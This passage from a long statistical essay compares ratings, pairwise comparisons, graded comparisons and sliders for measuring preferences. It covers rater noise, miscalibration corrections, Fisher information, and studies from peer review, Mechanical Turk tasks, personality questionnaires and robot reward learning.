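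They also applied their noise estimates to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The estimated barrier was 0.669 stars, while the winning system had an error of 0.857 stars. Noise that no algorithm could remove would therefore account for about 61% of the winner's squared error. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that Netflix customers are as inconsistent about films as 67 survey participants were about trailers.

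Systems close to the barrier are also hard to rank. When Jasberg and Sizov tested three recommenders on the repeated ratings, the order of the three changed between rounds, although the people and trailers were the same.

Asking people to rate items again can lower the barrier, because averaging their answers reduces noise. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had users re-rate items and used the new answers to clean up the data, which made recommendations considerably more accurate. Since re-rating everything is impractical, they also studied the gains from re-rating only some items.

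### How many steps should a scale have?

Some inconsistency may come from the scale itself. Someone who thinks a trailer deserves three and a half stars has to choose three or four, and may choose differently each time. A finer scale avoids this but may require distinctions that people can't make reliably.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant, such as the promptness of service. Each person used eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 options and one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire. The table shows the correlation between the two occasions for some of the scales, and how people rated each scale out of 100.

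| Options | Retest correlation | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

The correlation was 0.88 with 2 options and peaked at 0.94 with 8 and 9. If both occasions were equally noisy, noise made up 12% of the variance with 2 options and only 6% with 8. The lower figure for 101 options is harder to interpret, because people wrote down a number on that scale and circled one on the others. People may also have remembered their answers from one scale to the next, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

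*Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), a later experiment with a personality questionnaire, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each of 1,358 students to only one scale. The scale had between 2 and 11 options or was a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark a position. Scales with 2 to 5 options were less precise, and going beyond 6 options brought no further gain. But the scales with fewer options did not show the same disadvantage in how well the answers matched outside criteria.

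*Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) tested another personality questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Scores piled up at the ends of the scale more often with two or three options. Answers to related questions also agreed less closely when there were fewer options, but this difference disappeared when agreement was measured with a statistic designed for ordered categories. Part of the advantage older studies found for scales with more options may therefore come from the choice of statistic.

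Two other studies are more favourable to fine scales. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability after a statistical correction was 0.64 to 0.67 with 4 options and 0.72 to 0.82 with 11. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* randomly assigned students to answer questions on their phones for two weeks using either seven options or a slider. The slider answers correlated much more strongly with separate questionnaires about mental health problems.

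Most of these studies combine answers to several questions, which partly makes up for a coarse scale. For example, five questions with two options each can produce six different totals. When someone rates a flat with a single score, there are no other answers to combine, so the number of steps on the scale may matter more than the personality studies suggest.

Extra steps on a rating scale add little time. Sparling and Sen's participants spent 3.9 seconds per film with thumbs up or down, 4.1 seconds with five stars and 5.1 seconds with a 100-point slider. Product reviews took 15.5, 16.4 and 17.1 seconds, since people had to read them first. Moving from stars to a slider added 25% to the time for films but only 4% for reviews. Across both kinds of item, thumbs and stars did not differ statistically significantly in time. Participants liked the stars best, at 4.2 out of 5, and the slider least,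 at 2.6.

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) found that ratings on coarse scales, such as thumbs up or down, provide less predictive value to users than ratings on finer ones. For single items, a scale of five to ten steps looks like a sensible default. It is more reliable than two or three steps and barely slower, and people seem to like it.

### Correcting for the rater

A scale can have a high retest correlation and still be useless for comparing people. A renter who adds 15 points to every score will probably do so again three weeks later. Her habit even raises the correlation, because it is a stable difference between her and other renters.

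The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average from her scores. A score then says how far a flat is above or below what she usually gives. To correct for people who squeeze or stretch the scale, one can also divide by the person's standard deviation:

corrected score = (score − person's average) / person's standard deviation.

If all renters score the same flats, subtracting each renter's average score removes any constant tendency to score high or low, and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores removes any uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale. But the division can also remove real differences in how strongly renters feel. A renter who cares a great deal about which flat they get and one who finds them all much the same will appear to have equally strong preferences.

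Subtracting each person's average score is riskier when people score different flats. Suppose one renter sees three luxury flats worth 70, 80 and 90, another sees three cheap ones worth 30, 40 and 50, and both score them without error. After subtraction, both sets of scores are −10, 0 and 10, so the best cheap flat ties with the best luxury flat even though it is worth 40 points less.

Assigning flats at random makes this less extreme, but some renters will still see better flats than others by luck. If the flats' values have a standard deviation of 20 and each renter sees four, the average value of her flats typically differs from the overall average by 20/√4 = 10 points. Subtracting her average score removes her personal shift but introduces this error of about 10 points. If personal shifts are typically only 5 points, the correction adds more error than it removes. With 100 flats per renter,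 the error would be only 2 points, and the correction would help.

Scientific reviewers usually score only a few papers each, so their case is closer to the example with four flats than the one with a hundred. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They cite this as an example of the harm normalising can do when there are too few scores to estimate each reviewer's habits.

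A statistical model can use the data better by estimating item values and rater habits together. In the simplest version, each rater's only habit is a fixed shift up or down. If two renters both score the park flat and one gives it 65 and the other 35, their shifts may differ by about 30 points, and the model can use that estimate to adjust scores for flats that only one of them saw. It can also make smaller corrections for raters with little data. The model works well only if the raters have enough shared items to link them, or if there is some other reason to believe that they saw items of similar quality.

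The model of the miscalibration must also be correct. Wang and Shah imagine two reviewers who score papers from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A correction that only shifts and stretches the scores would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, above the maximum of 1.

If each person scores only one item, even the simplest model fails, because two scores can't determine two values and two personal shifts. This situation is common in A/B tests, where a company shows each visitor one of two web page designs.

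Preventing miscalibration may be easier than correcting it. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference item, such as the $2 bus ride in their taxi question, gives people a common anchor for their answers. That seems plausible, but they tested their method in simulations, which can't show how much an anchor helps real people.

### Are miscalibrated scores worth more than rankings?

Wang and Shah proved that scores can be informative beyond the order in which each person ranks items, even if nothing is known about how people use the scale, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In their basic case, there are two papers and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides who scores which paper. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way, as long as that reviewer would always give a better paper a higher score. Since each reviewer scores only one paper, there are no rankings to use,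 and someone without the scores can only guess which paper is better.

Let B be the value of the better paper and W the value of the worse one, and let f and g be the two reviewers' scales. The gap is the better paper's score minus the worse paper's score:

- if the first reviewer gets the better paper, gap₁ = f(B) − g(W)
- if the second reviewer gets the better paper, gap₂ = g(B) − f(W)

Adding the two gaps and rearranging the terms gives

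gap₁ + gap₂ = [f(B) − f(W)] + [g(B) − g(W)].

Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score. So at least one of the gaps is positive. The other may be negative, which means the worse paper gets the higher score under that assignment, but its lead is always smaller than the better paper's lead under the other assignment.

This suggests trusting the scores more when they are further apart. Wang and Shah's rule picks the paper with the higher score with probability

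½ + ½h(d),

where d is the size of the gap and h is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, such as d/(1 + d). If one of the assignments is misleading, the overall chance of being right is ½ + ¼[h(larger gap) − h(smaller gap)]. This is more than one half because h always rises. If neither assignment is misleading, the chance is above one half in at least one of them and never below it.

In their example, the papers are worth 4 and 7. The first reviewer would score them 1 and 5, and the second 6 and 8. If the second reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 8 and the worse one scores 1, so the rule is right with probability ½ + ½ × 7/8 ≈ 94%. If the first reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 5 and the worse one scores 6, so the rule is right only 25% of the time. The average over the two assignments is 59%. Always picking the higher score would be right under only one of the two assignments,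 which is no better than guessing.

The rule for picking the better paper has to involve chance. Suppose all papers are worth between 0 and 1, the first reviewer reports a paper's true value, and the second adds 1. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so picking the higher score is no better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah show that every other non-random rule also does no better than a coin toss for some pair of scales.

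The theorem guarantees that the rule beats guessing, but not by any particular amount, and the gain can be small. If the two papers' values are drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and the second reviewer adds 1, the rule with h(d) = d/(1 + d) is right 54.5% of the time. If the second reviewer adds 10, the figure falls to about 50.1%.

The rule also performs poorly when people use the scale in the same way. If both reviewers report the true values, the same version of the rule is right only 61% of the time, while picking the higher score would always be right. Someone with good reason to believe the reviewers use similar scales should therefore give the scores more weight than this rule does.

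Wang and Shah extend the result to A/B tests by pairing each score for one design with a score for the other, applying the rule to each pair, and taking a majority vote. The vote can turn a small advantage into a reliable answer, but it may require many people. If each pair independently gave the right answer 54.5% of the time, the vote would need about 330 pairs, or 660 people, to be right 95% of the time. Comparing the two designs' average scores can do no better than guessing, however many people take part, if one person's scores are extreme enough to decide the result.

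The theorem also covers independent random noise in the scores, provided that all the errors come from the same distribution. But like the data processing inequality, it covers only rankings derived from the scores, so it doesn't show that asking for scores is better than asking for comparisons. If one reviewer could read both papers and compare them without error, that one comparison would show which is better. Wang and Shah limit their argument to careful work such as peer review, and note that in quick online tasks people's scores may not even match their own rankings.

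## How much does one answer tell, and how much does a minute of answering tell?

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, while scores and graded comparisons have more, so noise and speed alone don't determine which format to use. Statisticians compare the formats using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from an answer. Here that quantity is the difference between two latent values. If one kind of answer contains twice as much information about the difference as another, a researcher needs half as many answers for the same accuracy, at least in large samples.

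### How comparisons reveal the size of a difference

Repeated comparisons can reveal the size of a difference only if the answers are noisy. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of three items with scores of 0, 5 and 4. With noisy answers, the third item will sometimes beat the second by chance, while the first almost never will. If people made no errors, every comparison of the same pair would come out the same way, so no number of comparisons would reveal the size of the gap.

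Let δ be the true difference between two options, σ the standard deviation of the noise in a person's impression of that difference, and z = δ/σ. In the Thurstone model, the better option wins with probability Φ(z). A researcher who collects N comparisons observes the share of wins, which varies around Φ(z) with a variance of Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))/N. To turn an error in this share into an error in δ, she divides it by the slope of the curve, φ(z)/σ, where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. The variance of her estimate is therefore

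σ² Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)) / (N φ(z)²).

If people could report their impression of the difference as an exact number, with the same noise, the average of N reports would have a variance of σ²/N. Dividing this by the variance from comparisons gives the information in a comparison as a share of the information in an exact report:

φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))].

In *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, Kipnis and Duchi (2019) arrive at the same expression for sensors that can send only one bit per measurement.

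| True difference ÷ noise (z) | Better option wins | Information in a comparison | Comparisons that match one exact report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 69 |

Reducing a number to a yes or no loses surprisingly little information for close pairs, but most of it for lopsided ones. Between z = 0 and z = 1, the better option's share of wins rises by 34 percentage points, but between z = 2 and z = 3 it rises by only 2, so the share hardly distinguishes a large difference from a very large one. With the noise levels from the Thurstone example, comparing the canal flat with the park flat (z = 0.71) keeps 53% of the information, and comparing it with the station flat (z = 1.77) keeps 19%.

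When samples are small, the formula still overstates how much we can learn from lopsided pairs. At z = 3, there is an 87% chance that 100 comparisons all favour the same option, and the difference that best fits such data is infinite.

If the noise is normal, no wording can raise a yes-or-no question above 0.64. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that this is the most information any one-bit message can contain about the average of a normal distribution. A question reaches this maximum when its dividing line is exactly at the true value. "Is the canal flat better?" puts the line at a difference of zero, which suits only near-ties. The letting agent could move the line by asking whether the renter would still choose the canal flat if it cost £60 a month more. If the difference is worth roughly £60 to her, her answer is close to a coin toss and contains about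 as much information as a yes or no can. The same paper shows that adjusting the line once, using earlier answers, is enough to reach the maximum in large samples.

The figure of 0.64 also depends on the shape of the noise. With the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison contains 3p(1 − p) of the information in an exact report, where p is the chance that the better option wins, so a near-tie gives 0.75. With Laplace noise, which produces more very large errors than normal noise, a comparison of a near-tie contains as much information as an exact report, and twice as much as a report that the researcher simply averages with others. This is because the share of yes answers locates the median of people's impressions, which a few wild answers barely affect, whereas one wild number can shift an average a lot. Comparisons are therefore especially useful when people occasionally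 give absurd numbers.

### What extra grades add

A graded comparison lies between a plain comparison and an exact report. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, give a general formula that covers every set of possible answers. For each answer, one takes the rate at which its probability changes with the true difference, squares it and divides by the probability. Adding up the results for all answers gives the information:

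information = Σ (rate of change of Pₖ)² / Pₖ.

One application of the model is to tennis, where a best-of-three match can end 2–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–2, so the result is a comparison with four grades.

For near-ties with normal noise, the formula gives the values below. The steps are the points where a person's impression of the difference passes from one grade to the next, measured in units of the noise. I use the best possible steps in each case.

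| Format | Best position of the steps | Information | Worthwhile if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0 | 0.64 | – |
| Three grades | ±0.61 | 0.81 | 1.27 times as long |
| Four grades | 0, ±0.98 | 0.88 | 1.39 times as long |
| Five grades | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 0.92 | 1.44 times as long |

With five grades, the renter would say "about equal" when her impression of the difference is within 0.38 noise units of zero, "slightly better" up to 1.24 units and "much better" beyond that. If grading is as noisy as a plain comparison, five grades give more information per minute as long as an answer takes less than about 1.44 times as long. More than five grades can add at most another 0.08 of the information in her exact impression.

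Grades help most when one option is clearly better. With the same steps, five grades keep 0.84 of the information at z = 1, 0.56 at z = 2 and 0.20 at z = 3. At z = 2, a graded answer gives about as much information as four plain comparisons, because people still divide their answers between "slightly" and "much" even when they agree which option is better.

Badly placed steps can cancel the gain. If people say "about equal" too readily, three grades give less information than a forced choice. For near-ties, this happens once "about equal" makes up more than about 79% of the answers. Badly placed steps can't make four grades less informative than a plain comparison, because a researcher can always merge "slightly" and "much" to recover the direction. These figures assume that people apply the steps consistently and that grading adds no noise.

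Even with a middle grade, accuracy depends on how far apart the items are. Han and colleagues simulated 500 items and widened the range of their values from ±1 to about ±1.8. In two models of comparisons with ties, the typical error rose by 8 to 10%, while the error from exact reports stayed the same.

### When comparisons beat scores

Suppose a researcher wants to know the differences between d items of similar value and spreads n answers evenly over them. If she asks for scores, each item receives n/d scores, and their average has a variance of dσc²/n, where σc is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The difference between two items' averages has twice that variance.

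If she asks about pairs, each pair receives an equal share of the n answers. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, derive the accuracy of exact reports of differences. With noise σo per report, their result gives a variance of (d − 1)σo²/n for this design. At equal noise, that is about half the variance from scores, since every report concerns two items instead of one. Plain comparisons of near-ties then increase the variance by a factor of π/2, or 1.57. The two formats compare as follows:

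- scores: 2dσc²/n
- comparisons: (π/2)(d − 1)σo²/n

With many items, one comparison gives more information than one score if the noise variance of comparisons, σo², is below about 1.27 times that of scores, σc². The factor 1.27 is 4/π. A comparison gains a factor of 2 by covering two items and loses a factor of π/2, about 1.57, because the answer is only a yes or no.

If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, σo² would be 2σc², and one comparison would give less information than two scores. The two would break even if judging the items directly against each other removed about 36% of that variance. For the renter, whose scores have a noise level of 20 points, silent scoring would put 28.3 points of noise in the difference, and the break-even point is 22.6. With the 15 points imagined earlier for looking at two photographs side by side, one comparison would give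 more information than two scores.

Comparisons have more of an advantage in small sets, because the exact limit for d items is 1.27 × d/(d − 1), which rises as the set gets smaller. It is 1.41 for ten items, 1.91 for three and 2.55 for two. With only two items, comparisons are better even if people do score the items silently, since each answer then draws on two silent scores instead of one.

Miscalibration also raises the limit when different people score different items. If personal shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, they increase the variance of a score from 400 to 625. Comparisons then break even at 28.2 points of noise, almost exactly the noise of a comparison made by silently scoring both items. If everyone scores every item, the shifts cancel and comparisons lose this advantage.

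Adding time is simple, because a researcher with a fixed number of minutes collects fewer answers in a slower format. With tₒ and t꜀ as the times for one comparison and one score, comparisons win per minute if

σo² × tₒ < 1.27 × σc² × t꜀.

If a comparison takes half as long as a score, its variance may be up to 2.55 times as large, so even silent scoring would be good enough. If it takes twice as long, perhaps because people have to read two long texts, the limit falls to 0.64. In the four Mechanical Turk tasks where comparisons were probably faster by a third to a half, the limit would be between about 1.9 and 2.55.

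### When the values are far apart

The limit of 1.27 applies to near-ties. If a comparison contains a share ρ of the information in an exact report, the limit for many items is 2ρ, which falls quickly as pairs become lopsided. For example, if the items' values follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the noise in a comparison, the average comparison contains about 40% of the information in an exact report, with less about items at the extremes than about those in the middle. Allowing for this, the limit drops to roughly 0.7, so comparisons must be less noisy than scores to give more information per answer.

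A researcher can also learn about a lopsided pair through comparisons with other items. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe the comparisons as an electrical network in which each compared pair is a wire. The more information a pair's comparisons contain, the better the wire conducts. In large samples, if the network is well enough connected, the variance of the estimated difference between two items equals the electrical resistance between them. Similarly, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the best achievable error grows with the square root of the network's resistance, apart from logarithmic factors.

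The same reasoning works for the Thurstone model. If two items are three noise units (3σ) apart, 100 direct comparisons estimate the gap between them with a variance of 0.69σ². If each item is instead compared 50 times with an item halfway between them, the variances of the two estimated gaps add up to only 0.15σ². The indirect method gives less than a quarter of the variance for the same number of comparisons, which is one reason the choice of pairs matters.

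### What holds in the worst case

These rules rely on large samples and on knowing roughly how the values are spread. Shah and colleagues instead studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method in the least favourable case. They assumed only that no value lies further than a known distance B from the average. With scores, the average squared error per item is then dσc²/n. With comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between

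0.0008κ × dσo²/n and (5/κ²) × dσo²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σo)(1 − Φ(2B/σo)).

In both formats, the error is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves it and doubling the number of items doubles it. The better choice therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of values. Having more items does not put comparisons at a disadvantage, even though the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items.

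The constants in the bounds are far too loose to locate the break-even point. κ reaches its maximum of 1/4 when all values are nearly equal, and the bounds then run from 0.0002 to 80 times dσo²/n. The large-sample formula gives a multiple of about 0.79. If B equals σo, the upper bound rises to about 10,000 times dσo²/n, although the corresponding factors in Shah and colleagues' simulations were no larger than 9. From the bounds alone, a researcher could be sure that comparisons are more accurate only if their noise were at most about a ninth of the scores' noise when values are nearly equal, or a hundredth when B equals σo. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work.

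The dependence on B reflects a real weakness of comparisons. Without a limit on how far apart the values may be, the worst-case error of comparisons is infinite, because when everyone gives the same answer, the gap could be any sufficiently large size. The worst-case error of scores doesn't depend on B, at least in a model where people can use numbers as large as they like.

### Estimates from five workers

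The Mechanical Turk experiments allow a rough test of the break-even rule. Suppose all pairs of piano notes were equally far apart. Workers who compared notes directly were wrong 20% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.84σo. Comparisons computed from scores were wrong 29% of the time. Each contains the noise of two scores, so this corresponds to a gap of 0.55 × √2σc. Setting the two gaps equal gives σo² ≈ 0.86σc². At this distance, a comparison contains 49% of the information in an exact report, so the limit for ten notes is 2 × 0.49 × 10/9 ≈ 1.09. Since 0.86 is below this limit, comparisons should do better than scores.

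By the same calculation, comparisons should be slightly more informative than scores in the spelling task, where the ratio is 1.27 and the limit is 1.42. For city distances, the ratio is 1.56 and the limit is 0.97, so scores should be more informative per answer. Comparisons take less time, though, which would make the two formats about equally informative per minute.

Shah and colleagues measured how well each format did when they combined several people's answers. In each of 100 rounds, they drew five workers at random from each group, then combined comparisons by fitting a Thurstone model and scores by averaging them. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 and calculated the average squared error. They also calculated a rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

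| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced the better order in all three tasks. They also had smaller squared error for city distances and piano notes, while the two formats had nearly equal error for spelling. The piano result fits the prediction and the spelling result comes close, but the city result contradicts it.

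A few very wrong mileages may have distorted the averages and caused the contradiction. Plain averages also did badly in the other two tasks, where they put a larger share of pairs in the wrong order than individual workers' scores did, although the individual figures cover only consecutive items. Standardising each worker's scores before averaging, or taking medians instead, might have improved the scoring format's results considerably.

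The squared errors are also large for both formats. If the true values were evenly spaced, someone who knew nothing about the individual items and placed them all in the middle of the scale would have an error of about 0.4. Only the comparisons of city distances had an error clearly below that.

The piano result is less secure than the averages suggest. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across draws of five workers, much larger than the 0.06 difference between the formats. If the errors were normally distributed, comparisons would have the smaller error in only about 56% of draws, compared with about 94% for city distances.

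Comparisons also have the advantage of speed, since workers needed only 49 to 60% as long to compare as to score in these three tasks. In the working time that five people spent scoring the paragraphs for spelling mistakes, about eight could have compared them. The near-tie in squared error for spelling therefore holds for equal numbers of workers, five per method, but not for equal working time.

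## Can people say reliably how much better one option is?

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" can make an answer far more informative, but only if a person means roughly the same thing by them each time and choosing a grade adds little noise.

### From an impression to a grade

Statisticians usually describe graded comparisons with an ordered-response model. A person reports the grade that contains her noisy impression of the difference, and her cut-points are the steps between grades. If the true difference is δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the probability of a grade that runs from cut-point a to cut-point b is

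P = Φ((b − δ)/σ) − Φ((a − δ)/σ).

Bürkner (2022) points out in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* that a single cut-point gives a plain comparison and infinitely many cut-points give an exact report.

*Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2018) gives an example with five grades, from "much more" for one item through "about the same" to "much more" for the other. Suppose two renters both value the canal flat at 70 and the park flat at 50, with 28.3 points of noise in the difference. One renter says "slightly" when the difference reaches 10 points and "much" when it reaches 40, while the other uses thresholds of 20 and 80.

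| Answer | Cut-points at ±10 and ±40 | Cut-points at ±20 and ±80 |
|---|---|---|
| Canal flat much better | 24% | 2% |
| Canal flat slightly better | 40% | 48% |
| About the same | 22% | 42% |
| Park flat slightly better | 13% | 8% |
| Park flat much better | 2% | under 0.1% |

If the letting agent codes the answers from 2 to −2 and averages them, the first renter scores 0.72 and the second scores 0.44. The first renter's preference looks 1.6 times as strong as the second's, although the two are identical. This stretching or squeezing of the scale is another instance of miscalibration.

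The agent could estimate each person's cut-points with enough answers, but a handful would be too few. Suppose a third renter has cut-points at ±10 and ±40 but a true difference of only 10 points. Like the second renter, he favours the canal flat in half of his answers. But he favours the park flat in 24% of them, compared with 8% for the second renter, which shows that he has a weaker preference and doesn't just use words differently. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares estimate one set of cut-points for everybody who answers a given question. This requires less data, but differences in how people use words can then look like differences in preference. Even a model with personal cut-points measures differences only relative to a person's own noise, because doubling that person's values, noise and cut-points together leaves every probability unchanged.

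### Whether to allow ties

The simplest graded comparison has three answers: one option, the other, or no preference. Researchers disagree about whether to offer "no preference". *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), which tests ways of cleaning up recorded speech, includes it, although an international standard for paired comparisons does not. The paper says the effects of including it are debated.

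The reason to offer a tie option is that a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. If 50 listeners prefer one recording and 50 prefer the other, the average preference is zero. It is also about zero if all 100 hear no difference and guess. The speech study therefore measures how often listeners state any preference separately from which way those preferences lean. However, people may declare a tie to save effort, and too many ties can leave less information than a forced choice.

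How readily people name a winner may also depend on whether they read or hear the options. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group judged material as text and another judged it as audio, and both also gave scores. When people named a winner, their scores for the two options differed by an average of 41.7 points out of 100 for text and 27.9 for audio. Readers may need a larger difference before they name a winner. However, the average includes very strong preferences, so it doesn't show the smallest difference people need, and when people declared a tie, their scores differed by only 3 to 4 points in both groups. Readers may therefore need no larger a difference than listeners do, but perceive larger differences between the options or spread their scores more widely.

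### Models for sliders

A slider can have so many positions that estimating a cut-point for each is impractical. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, propose a family of models that avoids this. A researcher specifies only f(r), the distribution of slider answers r that people would give about two equally good options. If one option's latent value is higher by θ, the probability of an answer r in its favour is proportional to

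f(r) × e^(rθ).

The second factor shifts the answers towards the better option. When the only possible answers are −1 and 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When f is the same for all positions between −1 and 1, the average answer is 0.31 at θ = 1, 0.54 at θ = 2, 0.80 at θ = 5 and 0.90 at θ = 10. Doubling the difference θ from 5 to 10 therefore moves the slider, on average, less than half as far as doubling it from 1 to 2.

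Tournesol, a website whose contributors judge which of two videos it should recommend more often, uses this flat version of f. A flat f is questionable because people who find two videos equally good presumably leave the slider near the middle more often than they drag it to an end. Other versions of f in the same family peak in the middle, and a researcher could check which version fits by showing people two nearly identical options.

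Fageot and colleagues proved three useful properties of models that start from a normal distribution of latent values. First, exactly one set of values fits best, and a computer can find it quickly. Second, changing an answer in favour of an option always raises that option's estimated value. Third, if the slider has ends, one answer can change the estimates only by a limited amount, which protects them against a slip of the mouse. Without ends, a single absurd answer could shift the estimates by any amount.

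A new win can nevertheless reduce the winner's estimated lead. If earlier answers imply a slider setting of 0.8 and the person chooses 0.5, the model's estimate of the difference falls. A plain comparison can correct an overestimate in this way only if the better option loses.

Fageot and colleagues simulated comparisons among 500 items to see how many positions a slider needs. The error fell as the number of positions rose, and approached that of a continuous slider. Tournesol chose 21 positions as a compromise between detail and simplicity. But the simulated answers came from the researchers' own model, so the simulation doesn't show whether real people can use 21 positions consistently.

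### Teaching a robot with a slider

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed participants pairs of videos in which a robot served a drink, and asked them to move a slider towards the video they preferred. From these answers, the researchers estimated how much each person cared about features such as the choice of drink, the robot's speed and the height of its path.

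Their model of the user includes saturation, meaning that beyond a certain difference a person always pushes the slider to the end. The largest gap among the renter's flats is 50 points, between the canal and station flats. If she reaches the end of the slider only at 50 points, she puts it at 0.4 in favour of the canal flat over the park flat, and at 0.6 in favour of the park flat over the station flat. If she reaches the end at 35 points, the positions are 0.57 and 0.86. In both cases the second position is one and a half times the first, so the agent can recover the ratio of the two gaps without knowing where she saturates. If she reaches the end at 25 points, the positions are 0.8 and 1, and the agent can no longer recover the ratio from them.

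A slider without noise narrows down the possibilities more than a noiseless choice does. Suppose a person cares only about speed and height. If she chooses a fast, high path over a slow, low one, the robot learns that the difference in speed matters more to her than the difference in height, but many combinations of weights fit that answer. If she sets the slider to 0.4 for this pair and 0.8 for another, the first difference in value must be exactly half the second, and far fewer combinations fit. Wilde and colleagues proved that a noiseless slider never leaves more possibilities open than a noiseless choice, because its position also shows which option is better.

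People's answers are noisy, so the model adds noise to the slider position before rounding to the nearest step. The researchers set the standard deviation of this noise at 0.35 on a slider from −1 to 1, based on a pilot with three people. If the noise were all random error, two answers to the same question would typically differ by 0.35 × √2 ≈ 0.5, or a quarter of the slider's length. But some of it probably comes from features of the paths that the model leaves out.

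The two main studies compared a 21-position slider with a choice of three answers, "prefer A", "prefer B" and "about equal". Each participant answered ten questions per method, and the computer picked the questions either at random or to be as informative as possible. The researchers then used models fitted to these answers to predict ten further slider answers, and participants rated the path that was best for them according to each model. The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answers, so higher is better.

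| Study and method | Prediction score | Rating of best path (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 people, three answers, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 people, slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people, slider, informative questions | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 14 people, three answers, informative questions | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 people, slider, informative questions | −28.8 | 4.5 |

The slider clearly improved predictions in both studies. With random questions, its advantage of 15 corresponds to giving each new answer about 4.5 times the probability, assuming natural logarithms. The models had to predict slider answers, which could have favoured the slider, but it kept its advantage in a further analysis of the first study in which half of the test answers were choices.

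Yet the predictions were poor in absolute terms. On the same assumption about logarithms, treating all 21 positions as equally likely every time would score −30.4. The models trained on three answers scored much worse than this, and those trained on the slider with informative questions scored only slightly better. Much of the slider's lead may therefore come from its models making fewer confident mistakes. The ratings of the best paths did not differ significantly between the slider and the three answers, perhaps because ten questions of either kind were enough to find a path people liked.

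Participants found the slider harder, rating its ease at 3.8 out of 5 in the first study and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three answers. They did not find it significantly more expressive either. Wilde and colleagues did not report how long the answers took, so we can't tell from these studies whether a slider gives more information per minute. The studies also didn't directly test a slider against a plain comparison, because the alternative included a middle answer.

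### Two, four or five grades

Researchers who design personality questionnaires have tested graded comparisons more directly. They ask participants which of two statements describes them better, partly because people who rate each statement separately can agree with every flattering one. Some participants dislike being forced to choose. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares quote one who complained that it was impossible to answer correctly when two statements ranked equally.

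*Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) tested comparison questionnaires with two, four and five grades against ordinary rating scales with the same numbers of answer options. With two answer options, ratings were more reliable than comparisons, but with four or five, the formats were similarly reliable. Comparisons with four and five grades performed about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first few grades. Participants found the comparisons more demanding than the ratings.

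That study also found signs that people differ in where they draw the lines between grades. With four grades, some people had a moderate tendency to choose the extreme answers whatever the question. With five grades, this tendency was weak, and so was a tendency to choose the middle answer. Both tendencies were weaker in comparisons than in ratings. The study recommends graded comparisons over plain ones, with five grades where extreme answers are a concern.

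Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*. They simulated 960 conditions and found that more grades generally made the results more reliable. They also found that some sets of statement pairs gave less reliable results, and more grades can't fully make up for badly chosen pairs.

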